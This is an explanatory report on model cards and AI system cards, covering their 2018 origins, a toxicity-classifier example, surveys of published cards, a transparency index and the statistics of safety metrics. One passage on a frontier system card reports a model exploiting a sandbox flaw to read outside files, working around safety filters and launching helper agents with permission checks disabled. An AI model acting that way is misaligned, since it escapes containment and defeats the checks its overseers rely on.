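# Model Cards and AI Safety Reporting: Words, Numbers and Automation

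## What is a model card, and what was it meant to do?

A model card is a structured document that a developer publishes with a trained machine-learning model, giving the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019. They proposed that every released model come with a card of one to two pages. The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish far longer documents that grew out of this format, usually called "system cards", and these have become the main public record of safety testing.

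A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written out by a programmer. During training, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until it does well on example data. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, including the tasks, the settings and the scoring rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare many models. A metric is the quantity they report, such as the percentage of correct answers. One evaluation can yield several metrics, and two models may rank differently depending on the metric.

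### The problem in 2018

Mitchell and colleagues wrote about models already used in health care, hiring, education and policing. Researchers had discovered systematic errors in several commercial systems only after companies had put them to use and the people affected had reported their experiences. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She then tested three commercial products that classify faces by gender. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The documentation for such products, where it existed, contained very little information about performance or suitable uses, so a customer could not have learned about these errors from it.

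Other industries had faced the same problem earlier. Car-safety testers introduced dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Makers of electronic components already supplied sheets showing how each part performed under different test conditions. Machine learning had no standard stress tests or standard format for reporting them.

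Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for seven kinds of reader. Machine-learning practitioners would check whether a model suited a task, model developers would compare it with others in the same field, and software developers would design products around its known faults. The list also included policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, and technically literate people considering how to adapt a model. The seventh group was the people affected by a model's outputs, who might use a card to understand the model or seek a remedy. Two pages is little space to serve all these groups, and the proposal left the study of how they would read and use a card to future work.

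Cards were also meant to influence developers. A team that has to report results by group must first run the tests, and Mitchell and colleagues hoped this would lead teams to find and fix biases earlier. They intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had already found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, not to settle whether to release the model.

### The nine sections

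The template has nine sections, each with prompts for the author. Mitchell and colleagues presented them as a starting point that developers could adapt.

1. Model Details covers who developed the model, when, which version it is, what type of model it is, its licence and where to send questions. This is description, and companies may keep proprietary training techniques to themselves.
2. Intended Use, also description, names the primary uses and users and the uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope entry takes its cue from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
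3. Factors lists whatever might make performance vary: groups of people, instruments such as the camera, and surroundings such as lighting or humidity. Authors separate the factors they think relevant from the ones they tested, and explain any gap between the two. The entries are words, but they determine what the developer will measure.
4. Metrics gives the chosen performance measures with the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, and the method for estimating uncertainty. A decision threshold is the score at which a system turns a graded output into a yes or a no. (In safety reporting "threshold" has another meaning, a result fixed in advance that would change the safety conclusion or the release decision.)
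5. Evaluation Data describes the test datasets, why the developer picked them and how the developer prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted difficult cases in the test data as well as typical ones.
6. Training Data should give the same detail where possible. Where secrecy or contracts prevent that, the minimum is a basic account of how groups are distributed in the data.
7. Quantitative Analyses holds the results, for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, with error bars or confidence intervals.
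8. Ethical Considerations is a place for prose about sensitive data, uses that bear on health or safety, steps taken to reduce risk, and possible harms with their likely victims, likelihood and size. An author who cannot determine these should record that they remain unknown.
9. Caveats and Recommendations collects what is left over, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that the results call for.

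Only the seventh section consists of measurements. Readers need sections three to five to interpret them, because an error rate means little without the test data, the decision threshold and the reason for preferring that rate to another. Mitchell and colleagues used surveillance to show why the choice of rate matters. The people running a camera system may care most about a low false negative rate, meaning that it seldom misses a target, while the people it watches may care most about a low false positive rate, meaning that it seldom flags someone who isn't a target. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommended that developers list all the error rates and state which they had prioritized and why. For digital cards, they suggested a slider so that readers could see the results at thresholds they chose.

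The original card was thus partly quantitative, and its most distinctive requirement was disaggregated results, which are broken down by group or condition instead of averaged together. Combinations of groups mattered as much as single groups. Mitchell and colleagues drew the reason from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others alleged discrimination against Black women. The judges observed that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so hiring figures by sex alone or race alone could not have revealed the problem.

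### A worked example: scoring toxic comments

The paper includes two sample cards. One covers a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that detects smiles in photographs. The other covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, which Google's sister company Jigsaw developed in 2017. Perspective API rates how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The intended uses on the card include supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments. Fully automated moderation and judgements about particular individuals are out of scope.

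Early toxicity models of this kind gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the model had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. To measure the effect, they wrote harmless and abusive template sentences and inserted about fifty identity terms into each. This gave them 77,000 test examples, half of them toxic, in which every term appeared in the same sentences.

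The sample card uses this approach to testing, together with a metric from the same paper. The usual metric for a model that outputs scores is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It doesn't depend on a decision threshold, and it equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model gets 1.0, and random guessing gets 0.5.

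Calculating the AUC separately for each term is not enough, however. Dixon and colleagues showed this with an invented model that gives every comment containing the word "short" too high a score, harmless and toxic alike. Within each group of comments the ordering is still good, and the AUC is 0.93 for "tall", "average" and "short". The bias appears only when comments about short people compete with other comments. Their remedy, pinned AUC, mixes the two in equal amounts:

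pinned AUC for term t = AUC( s(Dₜ) + s(D) ), with s(Dₜ) and s(D) the same size

Here s(Dₜ) is a sample of comments containing the term, and s(D) is a sample of comments in general. In the invented example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two terms.

The card presents the real classifier's results as charts. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later gave numbers for the same first version and for version 6, whereas the card compares the first version with version 5. Seven of the paper's fourteen terms are shown here.

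| Identity term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| american | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| white | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Version 1 performed much worse on some terms than on others, though the plain average of its fourteen figures, about 0.96, looks good. In the mix for "american", it put about 2 in every 100 pairs of comments in the wrong order, compared with about 15 in 100 for "homosexual". A website that automatically removed high-scoring comments would have silenced a good deal of ordinary conversation among gay users.

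An overall score can also fail to show that a problem has been reduced. Dixon and colleagues retrained a similar research model after adding 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms to its training data. The AUC on a general test set of real comments barely changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959, but the sum of the differences between terms in false positive rate fell by about 29%.

Users had already run into the fault in this example, and Jigsaw had already worked on it, before Mitchell and colleagues wrote the card. The example shows what a breakdown can reveal, but it is not evidence that a card would have caught the problem in time. The metric, pinned AUC, can also change when only the test data changes. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay", version 1's figure for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Pinned AUC is a weighted average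 of four comparisons (within the group, within the background, and between the two in each direction), and the weights shift when one group has a larger share of toxic comments than the others. Real data usually has such imbalances, so readers need the card's entry on evaluation data to interpret the figure.

The smile detector adds an example in which two factors, age and gender, interact. At a decision threshold of 0.5, all four of its overall error rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. Among older men, a much larger share of its "smiling" predictions were wrong than in other groups, while among men as a whole it missed many real smiles. The card also lists skin type as a relevant factor but gives no results for it, because the photographs had no skin type labels. The card notes this omission under caveats.

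### Related documents

Several related formats have similar names but document different things. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) asked the makers of every dataset to document its motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM, proposed a supplier's declaration for an AI service, which may combine several models. The declaration would cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.

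The term "system card" has changed its meaning. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper from Meta, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues used it for an overview of a whole machine-learning system, showing how its components interact and how it uses people's data. Developers of the most capable models now use it for a longer report on a model and its safeguards, published at release and focused on safety testing. A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of how likely its models are to cause serious harm, and is separate from the card for any one release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, requires the company's risk reports to bring together the evidence on capabilities, the ways a model might cause catastrophe and the protections in place, and then give an overall judgement of the risk.

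### Why general-purpose models fit the template badly

The template suits a model with one job. Google's *Face Detection*, a later card for a model that finds faces in images, follows it easily, and someone planning to use a face detector can act on each fact it reports. It gives an overall score on each of three test sets (0.84, 0.92 and 0.94 out of 1), reports gaps of under 3% between demographic groups in the share of faces found, and warns that the model may miss blurred, badly lit or half-hidden faces.

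A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, will attempt almost any request. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for broadly defined uses and thought their framework could document any trained model, but the choice of groups to compare, metrics and test data all depend on the intended use. If that use includes drafting letters, writing software, discussing symptoms and whatever else users come up with, a developer has no obvious place to stop testing and no obvious set of groups to compare. Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, point out that the original guidance does not require authors to link each capability to its benchmark, prompting method and metric.

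A larger difficulty is how the template handles dangerous capabilities. In both sample cards, some group is harmed because the model does its job badly. Developers of general-purpose models must also worry about a model that does a job well. Anthropic's policy, for example, addresses systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons. A high score on a test of that ability is a sign of danger, and none of the nine sections is designed for such a result. The closest match is a pair of prompts under Ethical Considerations, about possible harms and about steps taken to reduce risk during development. Dhar and colleagues accept that authors can adapt the template, but they find in it no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Developers who added that material went far beyond the two-page format. The system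 card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

Safeguards raise a further problem because many of them, such as filters that block certain requests and rules about who may have access, are outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model that the company released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. A card about the model alone would have the same entries for both, even though a user could get help from one that they couldn't get from the other.

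## What do published cards contain, and what do they leave out?

Published model cards fall into two very different groups. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository with a card of a few lines, or with no card at all. The companies that build the most capable models publish cards as long as books. Averages across the two groups would therefore misrepresent both.

### Cards for openly shared models

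Hugging Face runs the largest public repository of AI models. A model card there is a README, a text file stored with the model and shown on its page. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted 2,305,649 models on the site on 22 December 2025. About a third of them, 753,881, had no README. Of the READMEs they downloaded, 14 contained 56 gigabytes of model parameters instead of documentation.

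Most of the models in that count have hardly any users. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked the models by downloads and sampled every 100,000th one. The most popular model in the sample had about 149 million downloads, and the next one with a card had just 102 downloads. People looking for a model to use are therefore much more likely to find a card than the raw count suggests.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when the site was far smaller. In October 2022 only 32,111 of its 74,970 models had cards, about 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a separate experiment to test whether cards attract downloads. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had cards by January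 2026.

The bigger gap is in what the cards leave out. Liang and colleagues used a program to search all 32,111 cards for keywords belonging to each standard section. Their figures are now out of date, but they show what people wrote when documentation was voluntary.

| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
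| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A developer already knows how the training went and can write it down in minutes. Evaluating the model and identifying its limitations take extra work, which probably explains much of the difference.

Some sections also contained very little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections had a sentence about results, and those results tended to be totals for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production use. Software had written most of the environmental sections. Completeness, the share of a template's fields that a card fills in, can thus overstate how much a reader learns, and it does not measure whether the entries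 are true.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) audited 100 Hugging Face cards and graded each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, often only in passing. About 20% addressed interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

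Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation in over 90% of cards, while Liang and colleagues found it in 15.4%. Documentation may have improved between the two studies, but the teams also counted differently. Mamirov and colleagues accepted a superficial mention and selected 100 cards spanning many types and sizes of model. Liang and colleagues searched every card on the site for a recognisable section. Sections are hard to recognise because their names vary so much. The 100 cards in the later audit used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation, and a keyword search will miss headings that its designers didn't anticipate.

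Chae and colleagues argue that even a well-completed card of the usual kind is inadequate for someone who wants to build on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers often train a new model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's ratings of the new model's answers. The new model can then pick up the other model's patterns of refusal, and cards seldom record the connection in any standard way. Safety sections also tend to include a warning that the model may produce harmful content, but not an explanation of what was tested, which attacks succeeded or under what conditions the safeguards failed.

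Their survey of the 500 popular models supports part of this argument. Safety-specific content appeared in the cards of 376 models (75.2%), but only 106 (21.2%) pointed to a policy on acceptable use. The first figure probably overstates how much safety information the cards contain, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, which can appear in disclaimers as well as in descriptions of tests. Among these 500 models, a model's popularity barely predicted how many safety keywords its card contained. The developer mattered more, with many keywords in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This is consistent with the table above, which compares popular models with the many obscure ones.

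Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would record a model's ancestry, the source of its safety training and its behaviour under realistic misuse. The card would include a use policy, which would also be written into the model's licence. Of the 500 models, 223 carry Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants broad rights to use and modify the work, so a policy published beside it has little legal force. Chae and colleagues concede that compulsory disclosures have often failed ordinary consumers, but argue that the readers of these cards are technically skilled. That is a fair reply, but they have no evidence yet that fuller documentation reduces misuse, and they list the question as open.

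### A frontier system card, section by section

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is a little over 200 pages long. Seven sections contain the evaluations. For each section, the table lists what Anthropic measured and, separately, the main judgement it drew.

| Section | Pages | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Chemical and biological abilities; speed-up of AI research | Which danger thresholds the model has reached; overall level of risk |
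| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the safeguards | How wide a safety margin the filters need |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Replies to harmful and harmless requests; child safety; self-harm; bias | Results mixed compared with Mythos 5 |
| Agents | 13 | Malicious coding and computer tasks; resistance to instructions planted by attackers | Result on influence campaigns inconclusive |
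| Alignment | 49 | Behaviour in automated audits; honesty; ability to evade monitoring | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's ratings of its own circumstances; its choices between tasks | Broadly similar to earlier models |
| Capabilities | 40 | More than thirty benchmarks in coding, mathematics, science and office work | Very little |

The three-page introduction contains only description. Anthropic names the kinds of training data (public web pages, public and private datasets, text that other models generated) but gives no amounts or proportions. It refers readers to a separate usage policy for prohibited uses. Training data and intended use, which had their own sections in the 2018 template, now get only a few paragraphs. The card still reports results by group in about three pages on a social bias benchmark and in some tests of different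 languages.

The alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends, again uses description. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain it, and read files outside. Because this was a single event with no score, Anthropic describes it and gives its own severity rating, which is low. The section also gives a measured rate for a related problem. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it caught the model working around safety filters, or starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, though this figure includes only what the monitoring detected.

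The judgements draw on the measurements but are not calculated from them by a formula. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with "some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in response to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to a score in the card.

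Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside groups did some of the testing. One of them was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which tested AI research ability. Anthropic usually tested Mythos 5.1 to find out what the model can do, and Fable 5.1 to find out what an ordinary user would encounter. Readers need to check which of the two a figure belongs to before they use it.

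### How the developers' cards differ

Published cards differ most visibly in length. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, collects 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. It reports that the system cards average about 30,700 words. The total implies a mean of about 21,600 words across all 22 documents, so the model cards must be shorter on average.

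Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses the documents into trading cards. That is still below the average for system cards. Campsie and colleagues note that xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

The documents also do different jobs. Some consist mostly of capability benchmarks while others devote more space to safety, and the number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Mamirov and colleagues compared five developers' documents from 2025 and found the emphasis different in each:

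- Google's for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety.
- Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised its environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses).
- xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.
- OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, with attacks on the model by several outside organisations.
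- Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the finest detail on the behaviour of the whole system.

All five companies have since released newer models, so the list is better evidence of how widely cards can vary than of what each company publishes now.

Few tests allow a direct comparison between releases. ARC-AGI, a public series of puzzles that test how well a model learns something unfamiliar, appears both in Anthropic's September card and among the headline results that Free Systems lists for GPT-6 Astra. CoBench, one of the tests behind Anthropic's judgement about AI research, is internal. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often have good reason to invent tests, because existing ones no longer capture the abilities or risks that worry them. But as a result, two releases can each include long tables of results and have few tests in common. Even where both report the same benchmark,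 the developers may have used different tools, a different subset of tasks or a different amount of computation per question.

Developers can also give different names to what looks like the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning that a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic's card has a section on "verbalized grader awareness". Readers would need to establish how far the two categories overlap before comparing any rates.

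In July 2026 the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula found similar practices at the other companies. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons with rival models and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, and that the company gave little prominence to declines in safety, reporting them beneath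 a reassuring headline.

Where a fact appears affects who will find it, and few people will read the full 28,000-word card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's much shorter summary, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, makes comparative claims in words, such as that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, and refers readers to the full card for more.

The full card may change after release. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. In the revision, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training the model and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labelled with the wrong model version. Both companies list such changes at the front of the document,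 but anyone who quoted the first version may now be citing something the developer has withdrawn or qualified.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares companies using 100 questions, each worth one point if the company discloses the information. Of the questions, 34 cover what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including tests of capability and risk, and 36 cover its use and effects after release. The index counts anything a company makes public, so a point may come from a website or research paper rather than the model card.

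The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports for the scoring. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

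| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores varied very widely around the 2025 mean. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The largest American developers were in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Developers that released their models' weights were not always open about other things. DeepSeek, for example, scored 32, and Alibaba scored 26.

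Wan and colleagues describe the fall from 58 to 41 as a deterioration. That is only partly convincing, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers made several of the others stricter and added 55 new ones, and the list of companies changed too. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Such reports produced much of the rise in 2024, because companies could use them to publish new information. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points.

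Some better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025, though its total score was still among the top three.

Frontier developers publish long accounts of their tests but very little about what went into the model. In the 2025 scores alone, companies earned on average 9.2 of the 34 points for ingredients, about 27%, against nearly half of the points in each of the other two groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. On Hugging Face, by contrast, training is the section that people fill in most often.

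No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

A high total reflects how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. Only 15 of the 100 questions come under the index's headings for risks and mitigations, and a company could earn those points by fully documenting an unsafe model. Totals also depend heavily on what the scorers choose to count. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article about the index, reports that xAI shares no information about its data, its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them, but Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80% on their own scale.

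The index assessed Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later Grok 4.1. They also allocated 45% of the points to safety tests and critical risks, and had language models grade the results of a web search. Across the 50 models they scored, the largest losses were for tests of deception (148 of a possible 200 points), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

### Absent disclosures and absent safeguards

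Child safety is one area where an empty entry proves little. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) checked the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. It recorded whether each generator had a card, and whether the card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

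Nine of the 14 image and video generators had a card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered all three subjects. OpenAI's card for DALL·E 3 covered only explicit content, and the cards for Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL and Z-Image covered none of the three. Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma had no card.

Kale and colleagues caution that a developer may have safeguards it does not document, such as filtered training data or blocked requests. It may also have little to report. Deliberately generating such material is illegal in the United States, even as a test, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or do not test at all. Some may also choose not to publish because a public comparison of safeguards would help offenders find the most vulnerable model.

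Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it. Chae and colleagues therefore did not count it in their survey of open-weight models. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded, so counting the policy would have raised the share of models with a use policy from 21.2% to about 40%. Leaving it out was still reasonable for their purpose, because a developer who downloads Qwen and reads its card will not learn that the policy exists.

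A card can also describe safeguards that the model no longer has. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, then upload it with a card copied from the original. Kale and colleagues add that disclosure puts little pressure on a developer when release doesn't depend on it, because a company can document that it has no safeguards against CSAM and publish the model anyway.

An empty entry matters more when the reader has no other way to get the information. A customer worried about rude replies or wrong answers can test the model. Testing whether it produces child sexual abuse material is not an option, because in the United States only law enforcement may generate such material, so what the developer chooses to disclose is close to the only evidence an outsider can get.

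## Which safety claims can be stated as numbers, and which need words?

Readers who cannot repeat a test have to rely on the figure in the card. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests. That figure is a safety metric, a number meant to measure harmful behaviour, dangerous capability or the strength of a safeguard. To interpret it, readers need to know five things:

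- The property measured. A "refusal" could mean that the reply contained nothing dangerous, or only that it opened with an apology.
- The population of inputs. Refusing 98% of blunt requests from ordinary users is much easier than refusing 98% of requests that skilled attackers spent a week refining.
- The test conditions. These include the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of attempts allowed and the elicitation, which is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and training, to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.
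- The uncertainty. One failure in 50 requests and 200 failures in 10,000 both give 98%, but the larger test pins down the true rate far more tightly.
- The threshold. A developer who did not decide in advance what result would be too low can call 98% reassuring, and could have said the same of 90%.

Statisticians define the quantity behind a test score in a way that makes most of these requirements explicit. In the notation of *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), slightly simplified, it is:

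θ = E[ ℓ(X, Y\*, Y) ], with (X, Y\*) drawn from D and Y from the model's answers to X

Here X is an input, D is the population of inputs, Y\* is the reference answer, Y is the model's answer, ℓ is the scoring rule and E means the average. If two developers use different scoring rules, populations or settings, they are estimating different quantities, even if both call the result a refusal rate. A test covers only a sample from D, so its result estimates θ with some error. The formula does not determine how large θ may be before a developer should hold a model back.

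Many testers publish the estimate as though it were the true value, θ. *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for these calculations, warns that a two-point gap between models on a benchmark of a few thousand items could often be due to chance. The usual remedy is to report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, ask for such intervals in proposed guidelines, but that almost no tools for small evaluations provide any measure of uncertainty.

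### Rates, grades and reasons

Much of a card is not a measurement at all.

| Kind of claim | Typical entries | What readers need with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | Share of attacks that succeed; share of harmless requests refused; software flaws found | The five facts listed above |
| Graded judgements | Severity of an incident; overall level of risk; confidence in a safeguard | A definition of each grade and the evidence for choosing it |
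| Statements | Intended use; threat scenarios; reasons for release | An argument that readers can check and dispute |

Graded judgements are easy to mistake for measurements, especially when the grades are numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The researchers defined each level across several kinds of harm, which makes the ratings more comparable than undefined adjectives would be. But they acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. The numbers also only put the grades in order, so a 4 does not mean twice as bad as a 2.

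A grade may also depend on facts outside the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns biological AI systems to risk tiers according to what they can do, who can access them and how serious the consequences could be. A system can therefore move to a different tier when access to it changes, even if its test scores stay the same.

No score can replace a statement of intended use, because the intended use determines which scores are relevant. The same is true of a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model, what they want, what they already have and which step the model would help with. Reasons for release also need words, because someone has to weigh benefits to some people against risks to others and defend that decision, even when numbers inform it.

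### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%. If users send 10 million similar requests, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need 30,000 trials without a failure. Monitoring of real use, such as Anthropic's, can supply that many observations.

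The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 1,000 requests consist of 50 requests, each reworded 20 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the test contains only 50 independent trials. The bound then rises to about 6%, or up to about 600,000 failures in 10 million requests.

The word "similar" matters just as much, because attackers search for a request that works and then reuse or share it, rather than picking requests at random from the testers' list. One weakness that the testers missed could therefore account for a large share of all later misuse.

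Whether a failure rate of 0.3% is acceptable depends on the harm. At that rate, 10 million replies would include 30,000 failures, which a company might tolerate if they were rude replies but could hardly accept if they were useful answers about making a biological weapon.

### Four failures against eight

Now suppose that model A fails 4 of 200 tests and model B fails 8 of 200. The rates are 2% and 4%, and a headline could truthfully report that model B failed twice as often. The 95% interval for the difference is:

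(0.04 − 0.02) ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) = 2 ± 3.3 percentage points

The interval runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points. Model B could be more than five points worse than model A, or slightly better, so these results don't justify ranking them. If the models were equally safe, each of the twelve failures would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin flip. Twelve coin flips split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time.

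The results do not show that the models are equally safe either. If the true rates were 2% and 4%, testers would need roughly 1,140 tests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could sometimes use fewer by giving both models the same tests and comparing the answers one by one, which requires results for each item as well as totals.

If a developer compares two equally safe models on 40 separate tests in a long model card, about two comparisons will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level by chance. If a language model scored the answers, its mistakes add uncertainty that the interval above doesn't include.

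### A detector for rare images

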